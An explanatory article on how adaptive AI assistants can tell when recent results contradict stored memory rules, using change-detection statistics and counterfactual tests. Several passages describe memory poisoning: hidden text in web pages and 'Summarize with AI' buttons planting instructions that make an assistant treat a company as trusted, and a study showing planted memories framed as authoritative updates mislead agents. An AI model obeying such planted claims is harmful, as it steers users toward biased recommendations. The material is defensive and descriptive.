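# When recent results contradict learned rules in adaptive AI systems, and when to ask for human review

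## What does it mean for recent results to contradict a learned rule?

Some AI systems keep learning after release. An assistant that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and replies in text) may save notes about a user's habits, a project's conventions or the steps that solved an earlier problem, and use them weeks later in a new conversation. These notes save the user from repeating instructions, but they can be wrong, because people and procedures change and because the system sometimes learned the wrong lesson. The first sign of a wrong note is often a run of poor results, since few users think to tell the system that a note is out of date.

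A *durable rule* is a preference, fact or procedure that a system has learned or been given and that applies across sessions. A *live outcome* is evidence from current use: a correction, a rating, a user action, or the success or failure of a task. A *conflict* exists when live outcomes support a different action from the one a durable rule prescribes. Two stored instructions that contradict each other are not yet a conflict in this sense, though acting on either may soon produce one.

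Suppose an assistant drafts reports for one user and follows the rule "this user wants long, detailed reports". The user accepted 45 of 50 past drafts. The assistant writes six more in the same style, and the user rejects four of them, accepting only the third and fifth. The rule calls for another long draft, but the recent rejections are a reason to try something else.

### Where a system keeps its rules

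An adaptive AI system can store a durable rule in the model's weights, a separate memory, or text files of instructions and skills. The location largely determines who can inspect the rule and how easily anyone can undo a change to it.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Developers or an automatic process have to train the model further on examples of the new behaviour to change a rule stored in the weights. The model then applies the rule without looking anything up, but nobody can point to the numbers that hold it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), once an experience has spread across the weights, it is hard to tell where the lesson applies, trace it to its evidence or delete it alone, and a successful edit to one fact can still damage unrelated abilities.

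A memory store is a database outside the model. When a request arrives, the system searches the store and adds the matching entries to the text that the model reads. A program can rewrite, date or delete one entry without changing the model's weights. However, an old entry may remain in the store but rank so low in the search results that the model never receives it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". Automatic summarising can also overwrite the earlier record that would have explained why a rule existed.

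Instruction files are plain text that the system loads at the start of a session or when it reaches a relevant part of the work. A skill file holds a written procedure for a recurring kind of task. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding assistant, distinguishes instruction files, which people write, from "auto memory", which the assistant writes for itself and which includes the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed. Anyone with access can edit either in a text editor. The model reads both as context, and the software does not enforce them. If two instructions contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily", even when one is a project rule and the other is the user's general rule.

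*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods by which programming assistants change themselves. Of these, 51 mainly alter notes, skills, tools and other resources, 43 alter the software that organises the model's work, and 14 alter the model's weights. Deeper changes can affect more later decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse.

The same survey represents a memory entry as a triple (*v*, *e*, Ω), where *v* is the knowledge itself, *e* the evidence for it and Ω the conditions under which it applies. The evidence corresponds to *provenance*, the record of where a rule or a piece of evidence came from, and the conditions correspond to *scope*, the range of situations in which a rule applies. A note can leave both implicit, which causes much of the difficulty when results turn bad. Someone who reads the note "use the test server" cannot tell whether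 it came from one remark or from a year of practice, or whether it ever applied to more than one project.

### What a live outcome can show

An explicit correction ("the office moved in March") is the most informative kind of outcome, because it identifies the error and often supplies the replacement. But it doesn't make clear how broadly the correction applies. A user who writes "shorter, please" may mean this document or every document from now on.

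Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn from large numbers of corrections. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which drew on two collections of real conversations, reports mixed results from using such feedback to improve a model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), giving the model the user's feedback raised the rate at which it resolved the problem by 9 to 32% on synthetic data and by 16 to 27% on real user data. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because a language model used as a judge often failed to recognise the response that had fixed the problem, and so undervalued the feedback. The two findings are consistent if a correction is good evidence about the answer it addresses but much weaker evidence about how the system should behave in general.

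Ratings are easy to give and count, but they provide almost no detail. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RegimeCouncil* that negative feedback may not specify what should replace the outdated record, and that a low score may mean only that the question was hard. Ratings measure satisfaction, so a high one may mean the user is pleased that the system broke a rule it should have kept. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes an example of a user who responded positively after the model complied with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round its safety restrictions.

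Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence and the most ambiguous. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used more than a million social-media events from pooled and resampled histories of real users. In nearly 64% of the events, the user skipped the content. A skip may express dislike, or the person may have been busy or distracted, so the researchers drew no conclusion from a single skip. They gave an explicit action one point and an implicit one half a point. A long-term preference entered the user's profile at 20 points if the evidence was explicit and at 50 points, or a hundred events, if it was implicit. A short-term intent needed 3 points. They chose these values by trial on their own data, for recording preferences, and nothing suggests that the same values would work for deciding when to drop a rule already in use.

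Task results look the most objective, especially in programming, where a test either passes or fails. A pass shows that the software did what the test checks, in the environment where it ran. The general lesson that the system drew from the episode may still be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues warn that one successful repair can leave an overgeneralised note behind. A failure is also ambiguous, since the cause may be an updated software library or a test that never ran. Even so, 99 of the 108 methods in their survey learn from execution results, and only 5 learn from human judgments such as reviews and corrections. Most of these systems therefore have very little evidence about what the developers wanted, despite having plenty about whether the code works.

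### Seven explanations for a conflict

A conflict between recent results and a learned rule has at least seven possible explanations, which call for different responses, so the conflict alone does not establish that the rule is wrong.

| Explanation | Everyday case | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A user who likes spicy food dislikes two spicy recipes in one week, as happens now and then. | Keep the rule and go on recording results. |
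| Drift: a lasting change in the user or the world makes a once-correct rule wrong | A user who commuted by train has moved house and now drives. | Replace the rule, and keep the old version with its dates. |
| A rule that is right but too broad | A user likes informal emails to colleagues; the assistant writes in the same tone to a court. | Narrow the scope and keep the rule inside it. |
| A preference that keeps swinging | A user takes up early-morning exercise, drops it and starts again every few months. | Record the pattern, find out which phase the user is in, and prefer suggestions that are easy to reverse. |
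| Sources that disagree | A user reports going to bed at eleven; a sleep tracker shows one o'clock. | Keep both with their provenance, and settle which source counts for the decision at hand. |
| Mistaken feedback | A user misreads an invoice and marks a correct total as wrong. | Check against independent evidence, show the user the result, and leave the rule alone. |
| A claim that a third party has planted | A web page contains hidden text that tells the assistant to remember a shop as trustworthy. | Quarantine the claim: store it without letting it affect behaviour until someone confirms it. |

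Several of these cases look the same at first. Two disappointing recipes could be bad luck or the start of a change in taste, and a statistical test can help tell which once there are enough results. Counting failures is less helpful for telling drift from an over-broad rule. If the assistant starts writing to courts as well as colleagues, complaints about its tone will rise just as they would if the user's preferences had changed, and it can tell the difference only by checking which emails failed. A system that mistakes this case for drift deletes a rule that still holds for most of the user's emails.

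Preferences that swing back and forth also mislead, because each swing looks like drift while it lasts. An assistant that rewrites its rule after every swing will often be one phase behind. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test around context-dependent preferences, oscillating behaviour and disagreeing sources, and they point out that records can conflict without any of them being false. In those cases, choosing the "true" record is the wrong task. Temporary needs are similar. An interest in Lisbon hotels may be strong for two weeks and end with the trip, so Jiang and colleagues keep short-term intents separate from enduring preferences.

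Companies already plant claims for commercial gain. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found them hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sends the hidden text to the user's assistant, which may then store an instruction to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count does not show how often these attempts changed an assistant's later recommendations.

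*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this kind of wording might work. The researchers inserted an invalid memory into artificial travel-planning cases and varied only its presentation. Presented as background noise or a recent passing mention, it misled the system in at most 2% of cases, so recency alone hardly mattered. Presented as a lasting update, it misled the system in 23% of cases when the system searched its memory by matching words, and in 12% when it searched by similarity of meaning. These rates were 26% and 14% when the memory was presented as an authoritative correction. Since a genuine correction from the user also reads like a lasting and authoritative update, a system cannot rely on wording to tell the two apart and needs a record of the claim's origin that its writer could not forge.

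### Changing too readily and changing too slowly

An assistant changes too readily if it discards a correct, months-old preference because the user once asked for a brief summary before a flight. It can also change too slowly, for example by still sending parcels to the old address after two complaints. Any setting that makes the second mistake rarer tends to make the first more common. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity (adaptability).

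*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with persistent memory, traces the problem to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 on neural networks that learn tasks in sequence. As the weights adapt to a new task, they overwrite what had solved the old one, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Learning can also fail in the opposite way, when the accumulated effects of earlier training make a system less and less able to learn anything new.

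In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a later drop in performance on an old problem counts as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that remains useful. By that standard, an assistant can drop the train timetable after the user has bought a car, but dropping it because the user drove once is a failure, since the timetable is still useful.

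Storing rules in a database instead of the model's weights prevents a new entry from overwriting the model's existing skills, but the system must still balance adopting new rules against keeping old ones. Ding and colleagues measured both plasticity, which they defined as adopting a valid, lasting update, and stability, which they defined as keeping an established state when the newer evidence is temporary or specific to one context. In 50 travel-planning scenarios, the system adopted valid updates 84% of the time and kept established states 92% of the time before the researchers added anything to its memory. After they added eight entries, the adoption of valid updates under word-matching search fell to 82% when the entries were unrelated, 50% when they repeated the old history, and 34% when they gave competing values for the same item.

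Stability did not rise to match these losses in plasticity, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Repeated history left stability unchanged, and with search by meaning, competing entries reduced it too, from 92% to 54%. The scenarios are artificial and the system retrieved only three entries at a time, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to products. But the results show that an assistant can be slow to change for reasons other than caution. It can miss a valid update because old copies of the superseded preference crowd the new one out of the search results, without getting any better at ignoring passing exceptions.

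## How can a system tell a lasting change from a run of bad luck?

Factory inspectors face the same problem when several items in a row are faulty, since the machine may be out of adjustment or the run may be chance. The statistical tests developed for quality control need only a sequence of outcomes marked good or bad, so they also work on the acceptances and rejections that follow a learned rule. They detect a change in how often the rule fails, but that change alone is not evidence that the rule caused the failures.

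### Six drafts as evidence

The user in the earlier example rejected 5 of the first 50 long drafts, a rate of 10%, and then 4 of the next 6. If the rate is still 10% and rejections are independent, the probability of four or more rejections in six drafts is 15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶, or about 0.13%.

The 0.13% figure is the probability of such a bad run if nothing has changed, not the probability that nothing has changed. The system also picked these six drafts because they looked bad. A sequence of 50 drafts contains 45 overlapping runs of six consecutive drafts, and the chance that at least one of them has four or more rejections could be as high as 5.7% for a user whose taste never changes.

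To estimate the probability of a change, the system has to assume what a change would look like. Suppose the user would now reject 60% of long drafts. Each rejection is then 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely after a change as before it, and each acceptance is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times as likely. After every draft, the system multiplies the odds of a change by the corresponding number, called a likelihood ratio. Four rejections and two acceptances multiply the odds by 6⁴ × 0.44², or about 256. If the system initially assigned a 2% probability to a change just before this run, the odds rise from 1:49 to 256:49, a probability of about 84%.

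The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Probability of a change |
|---|---|
| Old rate 10%, new rate 60%, prior 2% | 84% |
| Prior of 0.5% instead | 56% |
| Prior of 10% instead | 97% |
| New rate of 30% instead | 50% |
| Old rate of 20% instead | 29% |

The last row is a realistic concern because a user whose true rejection rate is 20% would still reject five or fewer of 50 drafts about 5% of the time. The record therefore does not firmly establish the 10% rate. Most rules in an assistant's memory are based on far fewer than 50 outcomes, so their old rates are even less certain.

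### The cumulative-sum test

The calculation above also assumes that the system knows when the change would have happened. In practice it could have come before any draft. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, handles this by keeping one running score. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give the update as

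*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ)), with *W*₀ = 0,

where *x*ₙ is the latest outcome and ℓ is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Bad outcomes push the score up and good ones pull it down, but never below zero, so a long record of success cannot build up credit that later failures would have to use up. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *b*.

With the rates from the example, a rejection adds ln 6 = 1.79 and an acceptance subtracts 0.81. If the score was at zero when the bad run began, it develops as follows:

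| Draft | Outcome | Step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected | +1.79 | 1.79 |
| 2 | Rejected | +1.79 | 3.58 |
| 3 | Accepted | −0.81 | 2.77 |
| 4 | Rejected | +1.79 | 4.56 |
| 5 | Accepted | −0.81 | 3.75 |
| 6 | Rejected | +1.79 | 5.55 |

The final value, about 5.5, is the logarithm of 256, because the score never fell back to zero.

The threshold, *b*, depends on how many false alarms the designer will tolerate. This is usually measured by the average run length, which is the average number of outcomes before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Setting *b* to the natural logarithm of the desired run length guarantees an average at least that long. For a run length of at least 100 drafts, *b* is 4.6, and the alarm goes off at the sixth draft, after falling just short at the fourth. For at least 1,000 drafts, *b* is 6.9, and the alarm has not yet gone off, but one more rejection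 would trigger it.

The survey by Xie and colleagues also approximates the average delay as *b* divided by the average step after a change. This approximation is most accurate when false alarms are very rare. In the example, the average step is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.75, so the two thresholds give delays of roughly six and nine drafts. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about three drafts to the delay, which is worthwhile for most rules.

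When the rates before and after the change are both known, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay for the same false-alarm rate. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) credits this proof to Moustakides in 1986, but calls the assumption of known distributions "extremely oversimplified". In the running example, if the test is set for a new rejection rate of 60% but the user's actual new rate is 30%, the average step after the change is about −0.03. The score then tends to drift down, and an alarm requires an unusually bad streak. With these settings, the test is quick only for new rates well above 31%, the rate at which the average step becomes positive.

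### Vote counters in agent memories

Many agents that store lessons from experience use a cruder method, a tally of successes and failures. For example, ExpeL starts each new lesson with two points, adds one for an upvote, subtracts one for a downvote and deletes the lesson at zero. ACE keeps separate counts of helpful and harmful uses and flags a lesson when the harmful count reaches the helpful count.

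Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Many Steps into One* that such a counter, if its accumulated credit is capped, is mathematically a CUSUM test for a change, though one that nobody chose. If successes and failures weigh the same, the counter in effect tests whether an item that used to fail 5% of the time now fails 95% of the time. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, successes still outnumber failures, and the score moves in the wrong direction. The best weighting for a change from 5% to 25% counts one failure as heavily as about seven successes. In the running example, the weight is only 2.2 because the assumed change is much larger.

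Without a cap on the counter, old successes also delay the response to new failures. With one vote per draft, the rule "this user wants long, detailed reports" starts the bad run with a net count of 45 − 5 = 40 votes. At a 60% rejection rate, it loses a net 0.2 votes per draft, so the count would take about 200 more drafts to reach zero. For a change from 5% to 25%, Zhou, Rong and colleagues calculated that an ACE-style counter has at least a 50% chance of never removing the outdated item, and an ExpeL-style counter at least an 89% chance.

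In their experiments, language models answered questions that require several linked facts, using shortcuts stored from earlier answers, while the researchers edited the underlying facts. A program checked a random 10% of the answers. Across 156 cases of a shortcut going out of date, the two counters left 50% and 47% of the shortcuts in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM test with weights fitted to each shortcut. The average delay was 4,069 and 3,949 uses for the counters and 67 for the CUSUM test, with delays capped at 10,000 uses. The counters were simplified versions that counted each checked answer as one vote, whereas a language model casts the votes in the original systems.

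Fast detection helps more when an outdated rule does more harm. On a timeline of real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, a typical group of answers changed by only 3.3% a year. The counters again left more outdated shortcuts in use, 84% against 37%, but the system that used them was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that certified its shortcuts before relying on them. A slightly outdated shortcut still beat working out the answer afresh. All of these results also depend on an exact check of whether an answer was right, which isn't available for tasks such as writing a report to someone's taste.

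A direct notice of a change is better than any of these tests. When Zhou, Rong and colleagues told the system about every edit and it discarded the affected shortcuts, it gave no outdated answers. When they announced only half of the edits, discarding alone left 325 outdated answers per 10,000 questions, and adding the statistical test reduced this to 28. An assistant could likewise use its tests as a backup for when the user does not mention a change.

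### Tests that need fewer assumptions

Unlike CUSUM, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not require anyone to specify the failure rate after a change. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced the algorithm, which keeps a window of recent outcomes and adjusts its length to the data. After each outcome, the algorithm looks for a point that splits the window into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it reports a change and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The designer sets only a sensitivity parameter, δ, and the rates of false positives and false negatives have proven bounds. ADWIN outputs a change signal and an up-to-date average, but not the probability that a change has occurred.

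The drawback is that ADWIN needs more data. In the example, the average rejection rate is 0.10 in the older part of the window and 0.67 in the newer part, which has only six drafts, so the gap is 0.57. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, samples of 50 and six need a gap of more than 0.8 when δ is 0.05 and the test has to allow for every possible split. ADWIN with such a bound would not react yet. If the user went on to reject 60% of drafts, the newer part would need more than 20 drafts before ADWIN reacted. A factory sensor can supply that many readings quickly, but a team that produces several monthly reports at a time could take half a year.

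*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead estimates how long the current situation has lasted. It computes a probability for every possible value of the run length, *r*, which is the time since the last change. The method needs a model of the outcomes within a run, such as a constant but unknown rejection rate, and a hazard, *H*, which is the probability of a change at each step. If changes come on average every λ outcomes and are equally likely no matter how much time has passed since the last one, *H* is constant at 1/λ.

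For each outcome, the algorithm works through these steps:

1. For every possible run length, it calculates how probable the new outcome was, given only the data from that run.
2. It multiplies this by the existing probability of the run length and by 1 − *H*, which gives the weight for the run continuing.
3. It repeats the multiplication with *H* in place of 1 − *H* and adds up the results, which gives the weight for a new run.
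4. It rescales all the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the estimated rate for each run length.

Suppose the 50 old drafts form one run, the hazard is 2% per draft, and every new rejection rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand. After the six drafts, the probability that a change occurred during or just before them is about 56%. This is well below the earlier 84% because the method must estimate the new rate from the same six drafts and allow for uncertainty about the old one. The lower figure is more appropriate for a system with no prior idea of what the user might want next.

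The assistant can use the full distribution over run lengths to detect a change, to judge whether it more likely happened two or six drafts ago, and to estimate the current rejection rate from the drafts that probably belong to the current run. Adams and MacKay tested the method on measurements from drilling a well, stock-market returns and dates of coal-mine disasters. In the drilling data, the detected changes lined up well with visible jumps. All three series had hundreds or thousands of observations, many more than the record behind a typical note in an assistant's memory.

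### Comparing a short average with a long one

A simpler approach is to keep one average that reacts quickly and another that reacts slowly, and to suspect a change when they move apart. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, built a memory component called PAMU on this idea. It tracks five features of a conversation: tone, response length, emotional tone, density of information and formality. For a numerical feature with value *p*ₜ at turn *t*, the two averages are

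SWₜ = (*p*ₜ₋W₊₁ + … + *p*ₜ) / *W*,

EMAₜ = β × EMAₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × *p*ₜ.

The first is a plain average over the last *W* turns. The second is an exponential moving average, in which older turns fade gradually, more slowly when β is close to 1. PAMU mixes the two into a single estimate, λ × SWₜ + (1 − λ) × EMAₜ, and turns that estimate into an instruction such as "brief" or "formal". It also calculates a change score,

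*C*ₜ = |SWₜ − EMAₜ| / (ε + √(Var(SW) + Var(EMA))),

where Var is the variance of each average and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A score above a set threshold can trigger a rewrite of the prompt or the memory.

The formula can be applied to the rejected drafts by counting a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0. With a window of six, β = 0.95 and a long average that starts at 0.10, the short average ends at 0.67 and the long one at 0.25. Dividing the gap by the variation expected at a steady 10% rejection rate gives a score of about 3.2. Six yes-or-no outcomes are too few for the usual bell-curve tables to apply, so this score has no fixed meaning as a probability, however decisive it looks. A designer would have to find a suitable threshold by simulation.

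Sun and colleagues added PAMU to existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of 50 very long conversations with questions about them. The gains were largest on questions about time. On these, with a 7-billion-parameter model, PAMU raised the F1 score of A-MEM, the best of the memory systems, from 17.55 to 23.23. F1 measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Gains on questions about a single session were often less than one point, and in one test on multi-session questions the score fell. Removing the change detector from A-MEM with PAMU lowered the average of F1 and a second overlap score from 22.35 to 16.24 on questions about time.

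These tests measure question answering, so they are weak evidence of whether PAMU detects changes in preference correctly. The direct evidence is one invented five-turn conversation. The user first asks for something short and funny, then at the third turn announces a serious task and asks for more detail, and PAMU reacts at that turn. Human judges rated its detection of preferences at 95%, compared with 45% without PAMU. But the user states the change outright, and it may last only as long as the task. If an assistant rewrote a lasting rule at the third turn, that could well be a false alarm, and the study reports no false-alarm rate.

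PAMU also measures response length and information density from the assistant's own replies. If the assistant keeps writing long reports, the average length stays high no matter how many of them the user rejects. A detector for durable rules has to track the user's reactions to the output, because the output mostly reflects the rule the assistant is already following.

### False alarms across many rules

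A threshold that seems strict for one rule can be far too loose for a whole memory. Suppose an assistant holds 200 rules, each with a 10% failure rate, and checks every rule once a week against six new outcomes. If two failures in six are enough for an alert, a rule that has not changed sets one off with a probability of 11.4%, and the system produces about 23 false alerts a week. Requiring four failures reduces this to about 0.25 a week, or one a month. The stricter setting also takes longer to catch real changes:

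| Failures needed for an alert | False alerts a week | Average weeks to catch a rise to 60% | Average weeks to catch a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 23 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 of 6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 91 |

For large changes, a threshold of four failures is better than two because it removes nearly all the false alerts and adds less than a week of delay. If one of the 200 rules really changes each week, only about one alert in 24 is genuine at a threshold of two, and few people would keep reading the alerts. At a threshold of four, about four in five are genuine.

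The strict setting is slow to detect smaller changes, partly because a weekly count discards the evidence from earlier weeks. A CUSUM test carries that evidence forward. If it is tuned to a rise from 10% to 30% and set to the same false-alarm rate, the delay formula above gives a detection time of roughly nine weeks instead of 14.

Memory systems built on language models show a similar trade-off. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) compared several of them on simulated conversations that included real changes of preference, as well as sarcasm, typos and weak hints that should not have changed the memory. A system that favoured recent entries had the shortest lag after a real change, at 2.8, but wrongly accepted 41.2% of the misleading remarks. One that relied on a fixed summary had a lag of 7.2 and accepted 25.4%. Even the slower system made many more false updates than a sensible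 threshold on repeated outcomes would allow, though a single ambiguous sentence is harder to judge than a count of rejections.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that controlling false alarms rule by rule limits their average number but not the share of alerts that are wrong. That share may matter more to the person who has to check the alerts, but nobody can guarantee it in the usual way. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that for any test with a finite average run length, the worst-case share of false alerts is 100%. If no rule ever changes, the system will still raise an alarm eventually, and anyone who checks at the first alarm will find only false ones.

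Their alternative lets the permitted error grow with the expected time spent monitoring. Suppose a designer will accept a report in which an expected 10% of the flagged streams are false alarms, and the report comes within 20 weeks on average. The limit is then 0.10/20 = 0.005 per week. One of their procedures also requires less evidence for some streams when there is strong evidence of change in others. This suits an assistant whose user has just changed jobs, because many rules about the user's work may fail at once, with only a few outcomes as evidence for each failure.

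### Where the tests fail

All of these methods need outcomes, and users provide few. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that detectors based on error rates, including ADWIN, depend on correct labels, which are costly to obtain. If a user comments on one draft in five, the stricter CUSUM setting, which needed nine outcomes on average, would need about 45 drafts. A rule that the assistant applies twice a year, such as how to prepare a tax return, will produce too little data for a statistical test.

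A test that looks for a jump can miss gradual change. Suppose the user's rejection rate climbs steadily from 10% to 60% over 200 drafts. The long average in the earlier calculation lags the current rate by about 19 drafts and the short one by 2.5, so the typical gap between them is only 0.04. Random variation in the short average is at least three times as large. Because the two averages rise together, the score gives almost no sign of the change. Comparing new results with a fixed baseline of 10% would eventually reveal it.

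Preferences that swing back and forth cause the opposite problem, too many alarms, because the tests flag each swing as a new change even when the swings follow a pattern. Basic Bayesian changepoint detection assumes that the rate after a change is unrelated to any earlier rate, so if a user wants long reports only at the end of each quarter, the system has to relearn that preference from scratch each quarter.

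The calculations also treat each outcome as independent, but people's reactions often are not. Four drafts may fail because they all used the same faulty spreadsheet, or because the user reviewed them all in a bad mood one afternoon. If the four rejections have a single cause unrelated to length, they are closer to one rejection. The odds of a change then rise by a factor of 6 × 0.44², or about 1.2, and the probability rises from 2% to 2.4% instead of to 84%. Grouping outcomes by day, task or source document before counting them is crude, but it prevents the worst of this error.

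A lasting change is even harder to detect in users who rarely complain if the system records silence as acceptance. Suppose a user objects to only one in five of the drafts they dislike. When their true rate of dislike rises from 10% to 60%, the recorded rate rises only from 2% to 12%. Compared with a user who objects to every disliked draft, the average CUSUM step after the change falls from 0.75 to 0.12, even with the test tuned to the recorded rates, and the expected delay at a run length of 1,000 grows from about nine drafts to 57. For a user who never objects, the recorded rate is zero before and after the change, so no threshold will help. The system can then detect the change only from what the user does with the draft, such as cutting it by half before sending it, or by asking them directly.

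## How can a system tell whether the rule caused the bad result?

Change-detection tests can show that a rule now fails more often, but not why. If the four rejected drafts all covered a merger whose figures kept changing, short drafts would have failed too. Finding the cause gets harder when the result arrives weeks later, after the assistant has applied many other rules.

### Why failure counts blame the wrong rules

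The simplest approach is again a tally, which gives each rule a success rate. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) tested such a score in simulations with 100 stored notes of known usefulness. When the system picked notes at random, the score ranked them almost correctly after 10,000 tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one). In another simulation, 30 very useful specialist notes came up only in hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%, compared with 78% for easy tasks. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the score tended to rank better notes lower. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to only 0.14.

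Notes that the system always retrieves together are also hard to score separately. Simsek paired a note with a true value of 0.90 with a nearly useless one, at 0.05, and both ended up with a score of about 0.49. The scores began to separate clearly only when the useful note appeared without the other in about 30% of tasks.

Real agents also fail for reasons unrelated to their memory. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory. It traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the rest. The note itself was wrong in only 20% of all the failures. In the other memory-related cases, the agent applied a valid note outside its scope, misused it or overlooked a better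 one. A system that deleted a note after each of these failures would mostly delete good ones.

### Running the same task with and without the rule

A more direct test is to do the same task twice, once with the rule and once without it, and compare the results. Kang and colleagues, at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and City University of Hong Kong, built this comparison into RegimeCouncil, a program that decides whether an assistant should use a stored fact. For each question *s*, it calculates the paired score

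*d*ₛ = *u*ₛ,mem − *u*ₛ,₀,

where *u*ₛ,mem is the result with the stored fact, from 0 to 1, and *u*ₛ,₀ is the result without it. A positive score means that the fact helped, and a negative one that it did harm. If the question was so hard that both answers failed, the score is zero and the fact gets no blame.

Suppose the assistant in the six-draft example had also written a short version of each report. If the user would have rejected the same four reports and accepted the same two in either version, the average paired score is zero, and the length rule did not cause the rejections. If the user would have accepted all six short versions, the average is −4/6, or −0.67, which is strong evidence against the rule.

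The comparison can also reveal a bad rule that appears to work. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) studied a simulated warehouse robot that learned the rule "wait" whenever a pedestrian was on its route. A check based on progress rated the rule good almost every time, because the robot started moving again once the pedestrian had walked on. They then replayed each episode with "continue" in place of "wait". The system retired the rule after the replays showed that ten waits were unnecessary or harmful and none were necessary. Versions without this replay kept the rule and waited about 500 times per run, compared with 148 for a set of handwritten rules.

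However, a single pair of runs is weak evidence because language models can behave differently each time. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved. If an agent fails 10% of the time by chance, a rule with no effect will look harmful in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of pairs and helpful in another 9%.

Irrelevant details of the prompt matter too. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model factual questions with and without one stored web page, keeping the surrounding text the same. In 10% of cases, moving the page within the prompt changed whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. Adding a page paired with a random question turned 14.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. The averages were more reliable. The same pages helped more with questions whose answers they contained than with comparable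 questions whose answers they did not, and this held in a second session and with a different model. A system should therefore average several comparisons before acting on them.

Removing one memory at a time can also miss a real effect. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed decisions in simulated household tasks from the same saved state, and 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons showed no measurable change in behaviour. Many memories probably had no bearing on the decision, but a duplicated fact would give the same result, because the agent can still use one copy when the other is removed. To expose such duplicates, the researchers varied which other memories the agent could see.

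### When the system can try only one answer

In paired mode, RegimeCouncil sends the user one answer and produces the other in the background, so the conversation does not slow down. This requires an extra call to the model. Paired mode is also impossible for many actions, since an assistant cannot send the same invitation in two styles and observe both replies.

RegimeCouncil's alternative is to follow its own recommendation 95% of the time and do the opposite in the remaining 5%, chosen at random. If *p* is the probability that it uses the stored fact and *u* is the result, the estimate of the paired score is

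- *u*/*p* if it used the fact,
- −*u*/(1 − *p*) if it withheld the fact.

This is inverse-propensity estimation, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) traces to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The division gives more weight to the option the system rarely tries, so the estimate is correct on average. Suppose the assistant would succeed with or without the fact, so the true score is zero. With *p* = 0.95, the system records 1/0.95 = 1.05 in 95% of cases and −1/0.05 = −20 in the other 5%, which average to zero.

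However, single estimates are very noisy. In this example, their standard deviation is about 4.6, although the true score must lie between −1 and 1. Even the average of 100 answers would typically be off by about 0.46. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that accuracy depends heavily on how often the system tries each option. If the assistant used the fact in half of its answers, it would need only about a fifth as many answers for the same precision, but it would ignore a possibly correct fact in the other half.

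### When the result arrives late

If a tax office rejects a form in May, the assistant has to work out which of the rules it applied in January was responsible. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simple way for programming assistants to link results to earlier memory searches. Each search gets an identifier. If a later result carries that identifier, the system links it to the search with a confidence of 1.00. Otherwise, the system looks for a recent search in a matching session and project and links the result to that with a confidence of 0.75. If it finds none, it makes no link. The 0.75 is a fixed setting, not a measure of how often such guesses are right.

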